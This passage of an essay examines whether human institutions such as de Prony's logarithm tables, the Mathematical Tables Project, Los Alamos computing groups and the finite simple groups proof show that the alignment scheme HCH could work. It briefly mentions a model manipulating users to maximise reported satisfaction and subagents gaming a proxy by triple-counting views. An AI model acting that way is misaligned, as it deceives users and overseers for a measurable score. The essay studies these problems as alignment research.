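# Do successful human institutions show that HCH can work?

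## What is HCH, and what may its workers see and remember?

HCH is a proposed method for answering hard questions with many copies of one person, each of whom works briefly on one small question. The name stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and refers to itself because the method is recursive. A person answers a question with help from copies of that person, who can consult further copies, forming a tree. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their operators want), proposed HCH as an ideal that real AI systems might approximate. Nobody can build it exactly, since it requires perfect copies of a human being and, in its pure form, an endless supply of them, but researchers can still ask what such a tree of people could do. Firms, sciences and governments offer some evidence, because they too solve difficult problems through people who each understand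 only a part. How well that evidence applies to HCH depends on how closely a worker in the tree resembles an employee or a scientist, and therefore on what the worker may see and remember.

### The definition

*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018, first published in January 2016) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this the best precise specification he had of "a human's enlightened judgment", but added that it had plenty of problems.

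The definition looks circular, but one can build it from the bottom. Let H be the person and Q the question:

- HCH₀(Q) is the answer H gives to Q alone.
- HCHₙ(Q) is the answer H gives to Q with access to HCHₙ₋₁.

At level 1, Hugh can consult Hughs who work alone. At level 2, he can consult Hughs who have such helpers themselves. The full HCH is whatever these answers approach as the level n grows without limit, but they may not approach anything. A commenter under Christiano's post pointed out that a self-referring process can have many stable solutions, some odd, such as a "universal answer" that persuades whoever reads it to return the same answer. Christiano agreed that if the chain of questions never reaches a bottom, the choice of person does not settle what HCH is. To address this, another commenter, Vaniver, proposed that Hugh answer whatever he can and split only questions that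 are too complicated. If every subquestion is easier than the question it came from, the chain ends.

### One question, down and up the tree

Ought, a non-profit that studied how to delegate thinking in small pieces, used 351 × 5,019 as an example in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. Suppose the top worker finds this too much to do in one step and sends two subquestions, 300 × 5,019 and 50 × 5,019, to separate workers. The first asks another worker for 3 × 5,019, receives 15,057, appends two zeros and returns 1,505,700. The second returns 250,950. The top worker adds these two figures and 5,019 for the remaining unit, and replies 1,761,669. The worker who multiplied 5,019 by three did so without knowing, or needing to know, what the product was for.

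Most questions of interest, unlike arithmetic, have no fixed rule for combining the answers to their subquestions. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sketches a tree for comparing two designs for a public transit system. The top worker asks which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The worker on costs asks about construction, maintenance and harm to the city's landscape, and about how to trade costs now against costs later. The worker on construction asks for comparable projects and how this one differs from them. Someone at each level then has to combine the answers, which the paper notes takes value judgements. The worker who estimates disruption from building works cannot tell how much the overall choice depends on that estimate.

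Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which you have 15 minutes, a computer and up to 100 assistants, all copies of yourself. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but they run so fast that you see their answers at once. If every assistant has 100 assistants of their own, two levels of delegation give 1 + 100 + 10,000 = 10,101 workers. Together they work about 2,525 hours, more than a full-time employee works in a year. A third level would bring the total to over a million workers and about 252,500 hours. But each worker still has only 15 minutes, so a top worker who used all 100 assistants would have nine seconds for each, in which to write the question and read the answer.

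### Four limits on a worker

Christiano's definition leaves open how long Hugh may think. As a comment under his post notes, HCH is a family of schemes that differ in who is copied and how much time that person gets. The version that matters for the comparison with institutions is the strict one that Ought tried to make concrete, which places four limits on every worker.

Each worker sees only their own question, not the question at the top of the tree, what their neighbours are doing, or why anyone wants to know. If the purpose matters, the worker above has to write it into the question, which takes up time for both workers.

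Workers also have little time and keep no memory afterwards. After a worker spends 15 minutes on the cost of tunnels, a fresh copy gets the next question about tunnels. In the ideal case, a worker's clock stops while helpers find an answer. For experiments with real people, Ought considered pausing the clock but rejected the idea because it would give people extra time to think. It preferred to pass the work to a different person after every subquestion, with written notes as the only link, so that one person asks a question and another reads the answer.

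The same limits apply to splitting questions. The worker who divides a question has 15 minutes and sees only that question. Workers can ask for help with the division, and Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated system could delegate even the search for a useful subquestion. But someone still has to understand the advice and act on it in the time left. Ought acknowledged that a mistake by the person at the top ruins the whole answer, and that a mistake lower down can do the same if the workers above are not careful.

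Finally, workers exchange only questions and answers, and only with those directly above and below them. Vaniver's comment gives the example of a mathematical proof. Hugh sees that he could prove a conjecture if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he asks for each separately. The copy who receives A finds that it needs three smaller lemmas, and so on. The same lemma may be useful in many places, and the tree may then prove it thousands of times, which wastes work. A worse problem arises if two branches make incompatible assumptions about the same thing. Only a worker above both branches could notice the conflict, and only if the assumptions appear in the answers.

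Workers do keep everything the copied person had already learned, including a language, their schooling, perhaps a profession, and their habits of judgement. The designer can choose this person and prepare them, but their education stops when they are copied. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, stresses that only the sort of person whose work the AI would imitate needs to be able to break down hard tasks, not an arbitrary untrained human. That person might be a sensible hire with no special preparation, or might have studied a long manual on how to split questions.

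An exchange under Christiano's post shows how much this matters. A commenter asked what Christiano thought a tree of 10 levels could do if each person had a day and 10 queries. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could pass one another references to stored information, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is not enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion working days, or three million years, so they disagreed over whether a billion separate days can do the work of a few consecutive years, not over the amount of labour. Copying a better-educated person only postpones the difficulty until a question requires concepts that person never learned.

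### Strong HCH

Christiano also proposed a variant, strong HCH, in which workers can hold longer exchanges and pass on references to other workers. In Ought's account, a worker who consults a helper receives a pointer, a kind of address, and can use it to send a follow-up message. Each message produces a new version of the helper, and the worker can return to any version or pass its pointer to someone else. Because nobody can save and restart a real person's state of mind, Ought would give each message to a different person and rely on the written record to bring them all to roughly the same state of mind.

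Pointers can also refer to data. No worker could read a list of a million items in 15 minutes, but a worker can receive a pointer to the list, open a small part of it, or pass it on unopened. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, also gives strong HCH an external memory that all workers can read and write. Zhu uses this memory to explain how copies of a person who knows no calculus could design a rocket, a case much like the earlier one about calculus. He thinks this would be difficult for weak HCH but possible for strong HCH, where knowledge would build up in the shared memory while workers came and went like ants in a colony. He admits some confusion about how this would work in detail.

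Strong HCH thus relaxes the rules on what workers may see and whom they may talk to, and it lets notes remain after their writers have finished. Each worker still has only a short time to make sense of the notes. Ought points out that with pointers the tree can run any computer program, because each worker can carry out a single step. This result is weaker than it sounds, because people with 15 minutes each would still have to write the program for designing a rocket.

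### The Factored Cognition Hypothesis

Ought uses "factored cognition" for any mechanism that breaks sophisticated thinking into many small and mostly independent tasks. The Factored Cognition Hypothesis is the claim that people who do not know the big picture can solve hard problems together through small, self-contained contributions. A subtask is self-contained if someone can do it without knowing the larger task it serves. Ought describes these contributions as "mostly context-free", and how much context they still need matters a good deal. Someone can answer "What is 3 × 5,019?" without any context, but to answer "Is this paragraph necessary?" they need to know the purpose of the essay and probably the rest of its text. One can always make a question self-contained by including the context, but this doesn't help someone with 15 minutes if the context takes a week to absorb.

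Ought treated the hypothesis as an open question and investigated it partly through experiments, such as a relay of programmers working on mathematical puzzles. Zhu is optimistic, arguing that difficult insights come from chains of easier ones. Even research in mathematics, he says, divides into listing possible angles of attack, trying each, and starting again on whatever new problem results. He suggests that someone with an IQ of 120 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in two billion years of reflection. This estimate rests on guesses that a person with an IQ of 180 would need 2,000 years and that each of three steps down in ability multiplies the time by 100. A larger problem is that his argument concerns one person who reflects and remembers throughout, whereas HCH uses a succession of people who are new to the problem and inherit at most some text. Hubinger suggests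 the hypothesis could also fail because some tasks may require flashes of intuition that no tree of people can reproduce.

### From the tree to a trained model

Alignment researchers took an interest in HCH because they saw a way to train an AI model towards it. Christiano and colleagues start with a human expert and a model that answers at random. In the amplification step, the expert answers a question by putting subquestions to several copies of the model and combining their replies. In the distillation step, the model learns to predict the resulting answer. At first the expert does all the work and the model learns to copy only the easy answers. The expert can then build on those to answer slightly harder questions, the model learns these too, and the cycle repeats. The expert splits questions only one step at a time, but if all goes well the model ends up approximating an exponentially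 large team of copies of the expert. HCH is the limit of this process. Hubinger notes that reaching it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

The method was attractive because it offered a way to train models on tasks "beyond human scale", such as economic policy, where no single person can do the job or reliably judge whether a machine has done it well. Developers otherwise train on a measurable proxy such as reported user satisfaction, which a model may learn to maximise by manipulating users. Christiano and colleagues tried their method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and it learned them almost as efficiently as a model trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program, rather than a person, broke the tasks into parts, and they say the experiments don't show whether people can break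 down interesting real-world tasks.

HCH can be capable without being safe. Hubinger treats alignment and capability as separate questions. Alignment depends on who the people in HCH are and what policy they follow, while sufficient capability depends on whether they can break every task that matters into easier ones. Christiano saw some tension between the two, since a more guarded Hugh makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect his interests. Human institutions are mainly evidence about capability, but Zhu gives an example in which the two questions are hard to separate. An operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue, and one group of well-meaning agents proposes increasing views as a subgoal. Another group, which does not know what the views are for, competently achieves this by counting every view three times.

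## How does the argument from human institutions run?

The case for expecting HCH to be capable draws on everyday experience of firms, sciences and governments. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. Individuals are bounded. One person has too little knowledge, time and attention to solve the hardest problems alone.
2. Institutions solve problems that no individual could.
3. They do so by dividing the work, so that each member handles a part and nobody has to understand the whole.
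4. So many people can do hard thinking together through bounded contributions, and a tree of HCH workers could do it too.

Steps 1 to 3 describe institutions as they are, while step 4 concerns a tree that nobody has built. To reach step 4, the argument needs the further premise that the divided pieces are self-contained. An engineer who designs a door hinge does only a small part of the work on a car, but knows what the hinge is for, can ask the people who design the door, and may remember an earlier hinge that broke. If the design depends on any of this, the division of labour in a car company doesn't show that an HCH worker could do the engineer's part.

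Ought made this kind of comparison, citing the division of labour in making an electric car, but noted that members of real teams know what task they are working on.

Christiano claimed less, and did not appeal to firms or governments in the post where he defined HCH. He described three versions that someone might actually build, which replace the perfect copy with a prediction algorithm, a reinforcement learner (a program that learns from rewards) or a market. He hoped that each version would be as capable as the algorithm or market inside it, but wrote that he didn't know whether to expect this. His intuition was that the version with a reinforcement learner probably could be, and that the other two probably could not. In a later discussion he said that, if all goes well, one can think of HCH as a person thinking for a long time, but that nobody knows whether it will go well. Rohin Shah,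 another alignment researcher, treated this comparison as mostly an aid to intuition. He thought the argument requires only that a large team of copies of a non-expert be as capable as an expert.

Ajeya Cotra, who also works on AI risk, illustrated the intuition with a house search. A buyer might consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and each neighbourhood has dozens of features that matter, such as safety and price. With many copies of themselves, the buyer could have one copy check one feature of one neighbourhood, another combine the results into a verdict on that neighbourhood, and others compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one remains. With 200 cities, 30 neighbourhoods in each and 30 features, there would be 180,000 checks. At 15 minutes each, they would take one person 45,000 hours, or more than 20 years of full-time work.

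The checks in this example are nearly self-contained, because someone can find out how safe a street is without knowing who wants to live there. The verdicts are less self-contained, because whether a quiet street is worth an extra half-hour of travel depends on the buyer's job, family and plans. The copies know these things only because they are copies of the buyer, and they would lack this knowledge if the question were where a stranger should live.

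### Simon's account of organisations

The idea that organisations make up for the limits of individuals is much older than HCH and owes most to the American social scientist Herbert Simon. Heukelom (2007), in *What Simon Says*, counts 684 publications by Simon and finds that their central theme is how people organise themselves to make decisions more rationally than any individual can. Simon was mainly interested in hierarchies, and he considered both the business firm and the computer to be examples.

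Simon developed his view of the individual, which he called "bounded rationality", in opposition to the classical model of choice in economics. His Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), lists what the classical model requires. Decision-makers must know every option, know or be able to compute the consequences of each, be certain how they value those consequences now and in future, and be able to compare them all on one consistent scale. Real people must search for their options, have only an imperfect idea of the consequences, and lack such a scale. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019), an essay on his work, gives his list of what limits an individual: skills and habits that are no longer conscious, values and ideas of what the work is for, and the extent of the person's knowledge. All of these limits apply to an HCH worker too.

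Simon describes several ways to make an unmanageable decision manageable. Instead of looking for the best option, people can decide how good an option needs to be and stop searching when they find one that meets the standard, which he called satisficing. They can replace a vague overall goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement they can measure. Or they can divide the decision among many specialists and coordinate them through communication and authority. Simon concluded that one can understand modern organisations only as "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute".

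HCH relies on much the same methods. It also has an advantage that Simon saw in employment, which is that a firm can put off deciding exactly what work it wants done. A firm hires a secretary, instead of ordering a fixed set of letters, because it doesn't yet know which letters it will need and the secretary doesn't much mind which ones to type. HCH workers can likewise wait until the need arises to decide what to ask, because their copies will take any question.

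Simon gives a reason why dividing the work should help, but he doesn't claim that the pieces are self-contained, and the case that first drew him to the subject suggests that they may not be. In 1934 and 1935 he studied public recreation in Milwaukee, where the school board and the city's public works department jointly managed the playgrounds. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the programme's aims and not to be competing for power, yet they argued continually over how to split the money between maintaining the grounds and supervising play. The advice in economics textbooks was to move money towards whichever activity would gain more from the next dollar, until the gains were equal. But nobody could measure the gains, and the two managers had incompatible ideas of what produced them. One saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, and the other saw it as a place where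 children could play with adult help.

Simon calls this "subgoal identification". When people cannot connect an overall goal to particular actions, they judge their decisions by a lesser goal that they can connect to those actions, and their choice of that goal depends on their knowledge, experience and place in the organisation. Simon and a colleague, Dearborn, later found the same pattern in how executives read a business textbook case. Sales and accounting executives thought the company had a sales problem, while manufacturing executives thought the problem was its internal organisation.

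Copies of one person would share a career, so they should disagree less than these executives did. But a copy asked only about maintenance still has reason to judge the answer by what is good for maintenance, and Simon says that the phenomenon is as common in individuals as in organisations. In Milwaukee someone had to decide how much supervision was worth giving up for better grounds, and neither department could settle this by doing its own part well. In HCH the worker above both branches would have to decide, with a few minutes and two short reports.

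### Do groups outperform individuals?

Much of the direct evidence on groups comes from small experiments, several of which appear in *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* (2016) by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group was interested in institutions as existing examples of intelligence beyond one person's. It suggests several reasons why groups might do better than individuals. Some groups supply more labour, as when ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. Others bring together different skills, so that a hospital can treat more kinds of illness than any doctor in it. Groups can also combine judgements, either by averaging estimates so that random errors cancel or by having members catch each other's mistakes.

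AI Impacts describes seven studies, and in most of them groups did better than individuals. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning problems and word tasks to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. Nobody solved the last two problems, but most of the suggestions that groups rejected there were wrong, and they were usually rejected by someone other than the person who proposed them. Gurnee found in 1936 that groups got through mazes faster and with fewer false moves. Gordon found in 1924 that the average of a group's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than individual guesses, and that larger groups had more accurate averages.

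There were also exceptions. Thorndike found in 1938 that groups were better than individuals at completing vocabulary tests and limericks and at solving crosswords, but not at making them. In 1952 Taylor and Faust found that groups of two and four both beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but that groups of four did no better than pairs. McHaney and colleagues found in 2015 that groups whose members had worked together before were better at detecting deception than newly formed groups, and cited earlier work in which new groups did no better than individuals. In 2010 Woolley and colleagues gave groups tasks ranging from visual puzzles to checkers, and found that results depended more on how well the members could coordinate than on how intelligent they were.

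These studies support the claim that groups can outperform individuals, but they provide little evidence about dividing one problem among people. As AI Impacts describes the experiments, members mostly worked on one problem together or made separate guesses about the same thing, and nobody assigned parts of a problem to people who did not know what the parts were for.

HCH could still use some of the same methods. A worker could ask ten copies the same question and compare their answers, or ask a copy to look for mistakes. Averaging would probably help less than it did in Gordon's study, though, because copies of one person are likely to share the same biases. Of the tasks in these experiments, making a crossword is perhaps the most like a problem that is hard to divide, since every word has to fit the words that cross it. It was also the one task at which Thorndike's groups had no advantage,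 although a single result from 1938 is weak evidence.

AI Impacts calls its survey incomplete and warns that the comparison with AI may be limited, partly because designers cannot easily separate a human into cognitive modules and so have fewer ways to build an intelligence out of people. This difficulty applies to HCH too. AI Impacts also asks whether there are tasks that large organisations still do worse than one human, and notes that people don't mean it as a compliment when they say a committee wrote something.

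### Some problems, most problems or every subproblem

The conclusion that many people can do hard thinking through bounded contributions is ambiguous. It could mean any of three things:

- Some hard problems divide into pieces that HCH workers could handle.
- Most hard problems do.
- Every subproblem of a given hard problem does, all the way down the tree.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and critic of HCH, accepts that some problems can be divided, and gives assembly lines as an example. But he argues that the approach is a viable way to align AI only if people can divide the large majority of real intellectual problems. In another comment he says, more precisely, that people trying to solve alignment would have to be able to divide every subproblem they met without missing any crucial consideration.

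Success with most subproblems may not be enough. Suppose a problem has 100 subproblems, HCH has to solve all of them, and each independently has a 99% chance of dividing well. The chance that all of them divide well is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 subproblems, it is about 0.004%.

Proponents can reply that workers who fail to split a subproblem one way can try another. If each subproblem can be divided in two independent ways, each with a 99% chance of working, both fail only once in 10,000 cases, and the chance of getting through all 1,000 subproblems rises to about 90%. But the two ways are unlikely to be independent. If one fails because the parts of the subproblem affect each other too much, the other may well fail for the same reason.

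Institutions are poor evidence about most hard problems because they choose what to work on. A commenter on Wentworth's argument asked whether big companies, by definition, work on problems they can divide, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire more people. If that is right, their success may be better evidence of how they select problems than of how many problems can be divided. A list of successes also leaves out the projects that failed and the problems that firms left to one person or never attempted.

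A finished product is better evidence about subproblems, but it is still not enough. A working electric car shows that people solved every subproblem involved in building it, but not that they divided each one into small pieces. One engineer may have spent three years on the cooling of the battery and understood it thoroughly. A firm can stop dividing the work when a piece is small enough for one capable person, whereas HCH has to continue until each piece takes 15 minutes. A year of full-time work, about 2,000 hours, would make 8,000 such pieces, and the car is no evidence that anyone could divide the engineer's work this way.

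Work that depends on gradual learning, as in the earlier calculus example, may be especially hard to divide. Ought said it was not entirely clear how a crowd of people with 15 minutes each could solve an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. Readers normally reach such an exercise after solving many easier ones.

A group's success also may not count as evidence for HCH if one person did most of the work. Wentworth points out that 100 people can do anything in a month that one person can, by letting one member do it alone, although he doubts that real groups always have the sense to do so. A group of 100 can also get more done just by putting in 100 times the hours. In either case, the group may not have divided a hard problem. The relevant test is whether a group can do as well when no member does a very large share of the work.

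For a similar reason, the size of successful companies proves little. A commenter argued against Wentworth that start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator sell for amounts roughly proportional to their number of employees. Wentworth replied that firms tend to hire because they have become valuable, and that Instagram had, as he recalled, 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. The correlation therefore can't show how much of the value came from dividing the work, though large groups may still be valuable.

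### What an existence proof is worth

Proponents can try to narrow what they have to prove. Cotra says that, as part of a larger alignment scheme, HCH only needs to break down the question of how good an AI system's proposed action is. HCH might then be useful even if many other problems could not be broken down. But a question about a proposed action can be as broad as the action itself. To judge an economic policy, for example, workers would have to break down every part of the judgement that matters, including how the parts affect each other.

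They can also answer that an existence proof still raises the odds. If nobody had ever solved a hard problem by dividing it, HCH would look much less promising than it does. This is a fair point, but how far the odds should rise depends on how likely we would be to see successful institutions if HCH could not work. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the claim that most hard problems divide finely enough for HCH. If the claim is true, successful institutions are almost certain, at say 99%. If it is false they are still likely, at say 80%, because people who remember their work and talk to one another could succeed anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

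(0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.24.

The estimate rises from 20% to about 24%. These figures are illustrative, and Wentworth disagrees with Shah and another critic, Wei Dai, about how much we can learn about HCH from the problems of real organisations. But the success of ordinary firms and governments can change the estimate only a little as long as it has another good explanation. An institution whose members worked under limits like those on HCH workers would be much stronger evidence.

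## Which human institutions have come closest to HCH?

Human computers, who did calculations by hand before electronic machines replaced them, probably came closest to working like HCH workers. Many of them saw only a sheet of numbers and never learned what the results were for. Scientists and mathematicians also rely on results they haven't checked themselves, but they see much more of the problem and spend much longer on it.

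### De Prony's logarithm tables

In the 1790s the French government wanted new mathematical tables to go with its new decimal system, and gave the job to Gaspard de Prony. The tables were to include the logarithms of every whole number up to 200,000. De Prony realised that even with three or four skilled helpers he would not live to finish. Then he read the chapter in Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* on how workers divide the making of a pin, and decided to divide the work of calculating logarithms in the same way. Peaucelle (2012) dates the calculation to 1794–1797.

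Charles Babbage, an English mathematician who designed calculating machines, described how de Prony's mathematical tables were made in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832). Five or six eminent mathematicians looked for the formulas that many people could most easily calculate at the same time, and did almost no arithmetic themselves. De Prony puts their number at four or five in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*. Seven or eight planners, who knew a good deal of mathematics, turned the formulas into starting numbers and later checked the results. Between 60 and 80 human computers filled in the tables by addition and subtraction. Nine-tenths of them knew no other arithmetic, and Babbage says they usually made fewer mistakes than those who knew more.

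Addition was enough because of the method of differences, which Babbage explains with a table of squares:

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

Each first difference is the gap between one square and the next, and each second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next. The second difference is always 2, because (n + 1)² − n² = 2n + 1, which grows by 2 whenever n grows by 1. A computer who receives only the top row (1, 3, 2) can produce the rest without multiplying or knowing that these are squares. Adding 3 to 1 gives the next square, 4, and adding 2 to 3 gives the next first difference, 5. The next row follows in the same way, from 4 + 5 = 9 and 5 + 2 = 7. This method works for any polynomial, though higher powers need more columns. Cubes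 have a constant third difference of 6.

Over a short range, a polynomial approximates the logarithm closely enough. *Tables du cadastre, volume 1b* (Roegel, 2011) reconstructs the tables for the numbers from 10,000 to 25,000. It gives an exact value at every 200th number and four to six levels of differences for filling in the others. With five levels, each new logarithm takes five additions, so a range of 200 numbers takes about 1,000 additions.

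That is more than anyone could do in 15 minutes, but the work is easy to interrupt. A computer needs only the last row of numbers to continue, so a stranger could take over with nothing lost. De Prony did not limit his computers' time or memory as HCH would, but he probably could have done so without making the tables worse. The computers also met the other conditions fairly well, since they exchanged numbers with the planners and did not need to know what the work was for.

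But mistakes could spread. If a computer makes one first difference in the table of squares too large by 1, all the later first differences are too large by 1, and the squares are wrong by 1, then 2, then 3. A planner could catch this by comparing the end of a stretch with the next exact value. De Prony also had two workshops do the same calculations separately and check each other.

But the people who divided the work did not have these limits. De Prony knew what the tables were for and was already teaching the method of differences at the École Polytechnique. He spent a few days in the country and came back with a plan. The mathematicians then had to find suitable formulas, because the older ways of computing tables could not be divided like this. If the person copied in HCH already knew the method, the top worker might manage the division in 15 minutes. It's much less clear that a tree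 of people who didn't know the method could have invented it. The work also didn't need to be divided very far, since there were only three levels and the computers never had to split their own tasks.

The scheme succeeded at arithmetic, but the tables were not worth having. *Un « éléphant blanc » en pleine Révolution française* (2012) places them among projects that consume large resources and come to nothing. The people adding up the columns could not have noticed this from their work.

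### The Mathematical Tables Project

The United States repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 1938, when the Works Progress Administration, an agency that found jobs for the unemployed, set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, David Alan Grier's essay for the Mathematical Association of America, describes a staff of 450 human computers, most with little mathematical training, and 12 mathematicians. The project was the largest computing organisation in the world by 1940, according to NIST, the US standards agency, and it eventually produced 37 volumes of tables.

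Gertrude Blanch, the project's mathematical director, had a doctorate in mathematics. She had to find methods of calculation and turn them into worksheets that the computers could follow. Useful methods were scattered over a dozen fields, so she sent assistants to search three libraries. As in de Prony's scheme, the people who divided the work knew far more than the people who did it, and nobody expected them to divide it in minutes.

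Blanch also needed a way to check the answers. Grier explains that people who use the same technique tend to make the same mistakes, so having two or three people repeat each calculation was not enough. She had the computers take differences of the finished tables. Suppose a table of squares reads 1, 4, 9, 17, 25, 36, 49, with 17 in place of 16. The first differences are 3, 5, 8, 8, 11, 13, and the second differences are 2, 3, 0, 3, 2 instead of a row of 2s, which shows where the error is. The check works even if everyone who calculates the square of 4 gets 17.

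HCH would need checks of this kind even more, since its workers are all copies of one person. But Blanch's check depended on knowing what pattern a correct table must have, and few questions outside mathematics have answers with a known pattern.

During the Second World War the project took on secret military work, and Blanch learned to hide the problem from the computers by removing descriptions of the physical situation, the units of the quantities, and the assumptions behind the analysis. This is close to what an HCH worker would experience. The computers could still do the arithmetic, but they could not tell when an answer was absurd, because they did not know whether a number was, say, a speed or a temperature.

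The human computers did keep their memories, and some learned a great deal. Many of the people who wrote the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a standard reference book, had learned their skills at the project, partly in lunchtime seminars.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

For security reasons, the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, restricted what many of its workers knew. This practice, called compartmentalization, imposed the first of HCH's limits on people whose work was more varied than filling in tables.

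The laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the atomic bomb, had its own group of human computers, which eventually grew to 25 people. *Trinity by the Numbers* (Lewis, 2021) describes how they worked. When a scientist submitted a problem, the group's supervisor, Mary Frankel, broke it into simple steps and wrote them on a form, so that several people could work on it at once. Most problems took from part of a day to a few days. Nobody officially told the group what the calculations were for. One computer, whose recollections the Nuclear Museum has published, knew only that the work was connected with the war and might end it quickly.

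This group did useful work without knowing its purpose, but only after someone had found a way to divide the problem. In late 1943 it struggled to calculate how neutrons would spread through the oddly shaped pieces of uranium or plutonium in one bomb design. According to Lewis, the laboratory's theoretical physicists took until the summer of 1944 to find a form of the problem that the group could process efficiently. So some of the world's best physicists needed months to produce good subquestions, even though they knew what the answer was for.

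A second group ran IBM business machines, which added and multiplied numbers on punched cards. Most of its operators were young soldiers with technical training. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that the Army did not tell them what the numbers were for, and that they finished three problems in nine months. Feynman then got permission to explain the project to them. By his account, they became excited, worked at night without supervision, invented better methods, and finished nine problems in the next three months, nine times their earlier rate.

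This is an anecdote, and later histories suggest a smaller gain. Lewis counts eight problems finished by the end of 1944, roughly nine months after the machines arrived in April, which is 0.9 a month. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project*, dates Feynman's talk to about April 1945. He finds that the group finished no problems that March and 12 from April to July, after the talk, which is three a month. The later rate matches Feynman's memory, but it is only a little over three times the earlier rate.

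The operators also began using idle machines to run up to three problems at once, with cards of a different colour for each. Archer attributes a major part of the gain to this change, which let them finish more problems, although Feynman notes that each one took longer. The group had also been using faster multiplying machines since November 1944, and in January 1945 Feynman took over its leadership from a man who had become more interested in playing with the machines than in supervising the work.

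One can reply that the new methods themselves came from telling the operators the purpose. Lewis credits the operators with the coloured cards, and Feynman gives an example of what people can do when they understand a calculation. A mistake on one card spread to its neighbours with each cycle through the machines, and the old remedy was to go back and redo the work. The operators noticed that the error spread slowly, so they ran a small deck of about 10 cards around it. The small deck went through faster than the full deck of 50, and they used it to correct the full deck while the main calculation continued. Someone whose whole task was to multiply two columns would have had little reason to look for this method.

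But the operators needed to understand the calculation to do this, and didn't need to know about the bomb. Morale may also explain part of the effect. The soldiers worked harder when they learned that they were helping to win a war, whereas a designer of HCH could choose a person who would work hard on any question. We can't tell from the anecdote how much of the effect came from motivation and how much from information, and only the effect of information bears directly on whether a task is self-contained. Nobody told the group of human computers what their work was for, so they are a partial comparison, but their supervisor gave them simpler work with less room for invention.

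Feynman's account of Oak Ridge, the Tennessee plant that purified uranium for the bomb, is better evidence about missing information. Most people there didn't know what they were making. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited because the plant kept getting certain measurements wrong, and he saw workers moving a tank of uranium in solution. They planned to handle the purified uranium the same way. The Army had worked out how much uranium a bomb needed and concluded that the plant would never hold enough to be dangerous. It didn't know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective, so a much smaller amount could start a deadly reaction.

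Nobody at Oak Ridge had asked how much uranium could safely be kept in water, because nobody there knew enough to think of the question. HCH could fail in the same way. A worker asked how to store a green liquid might give an answer that is good for most green liquids, and if the worker who asked did not know about slow neutrons, they would have no reason to ask for more.

When Feynman inspected the plant, he found that Segrè had noticed many boxes in one room but missed others just behind the wall, in the next room. If two workers each checked one room, both might report that their room was safe, even though the two sets of boxes together were unsafe. Someone above them would have to know that neutrons pass through walls and ask about the rooms together.

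The Army wanted Feynman to give the plant's staff rules to follow without explaining them. He replied that people could not follow the rules safely unless they understood the reasons for them, and a colonel let him explain. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations and began to redesign the plant.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Pure mathematicians divide their work differently. They know its purpose but rely on proofs they may never have read. The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and reverse. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as prime numbers are of whole numbers. The classification proves that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions.

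The proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to more than 10,000 pages in several hundred articles by about 100 authors, most of whom worked between the 1950s and the early 1980s. A finished theorem is in some ways an ideal answer to a subquestion. In 1963 Walter Feit and John Thompson proved that a finite simple group with an odd number of elements must be cyclic, meaning that combining one element with itself repeatedly produces all the others. Later authors could use this result without working through its 255-page proof.

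The mathematicians' tasks were nothing like an HCH worker's, though. They spent years on their parts, read one another's papers and met at conferences. Daniel Gorenstein, who did most to organise the effort, had worked on finite groups for more than a decade when he set out a programme for completing the proof in 1972, and he could revise it as new results came in. So the person who divided the problem knew it well and understood how the parts fit together.

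Gorenstein announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but the argument for one class of groups, called quasithin, existed only as a long unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap about 20 years later, in 2004, with two volumes totaling more than 1,200 pages. An HCH worker who was told "the quasithin case is done" would also risk relying on an unfinished argument. The worker could ask others to check the proof, but they would need a way to divide something that long while keeping track of how its parts depend on each other.

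Mathematicians also worry about losing the expertise needed to follow the proof. Many of those who understood how its pieces fit together have retired or died, and few younger mathematicians have learned the details. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon began writing a shorter, more unified version partly for this reason, and others have continued the work since Gorenstein died in 1992. The original articles are still in libraries, but mathematicians would have much less to worry about if newcomers could easily learn the proof from them.

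### The first Polymath project

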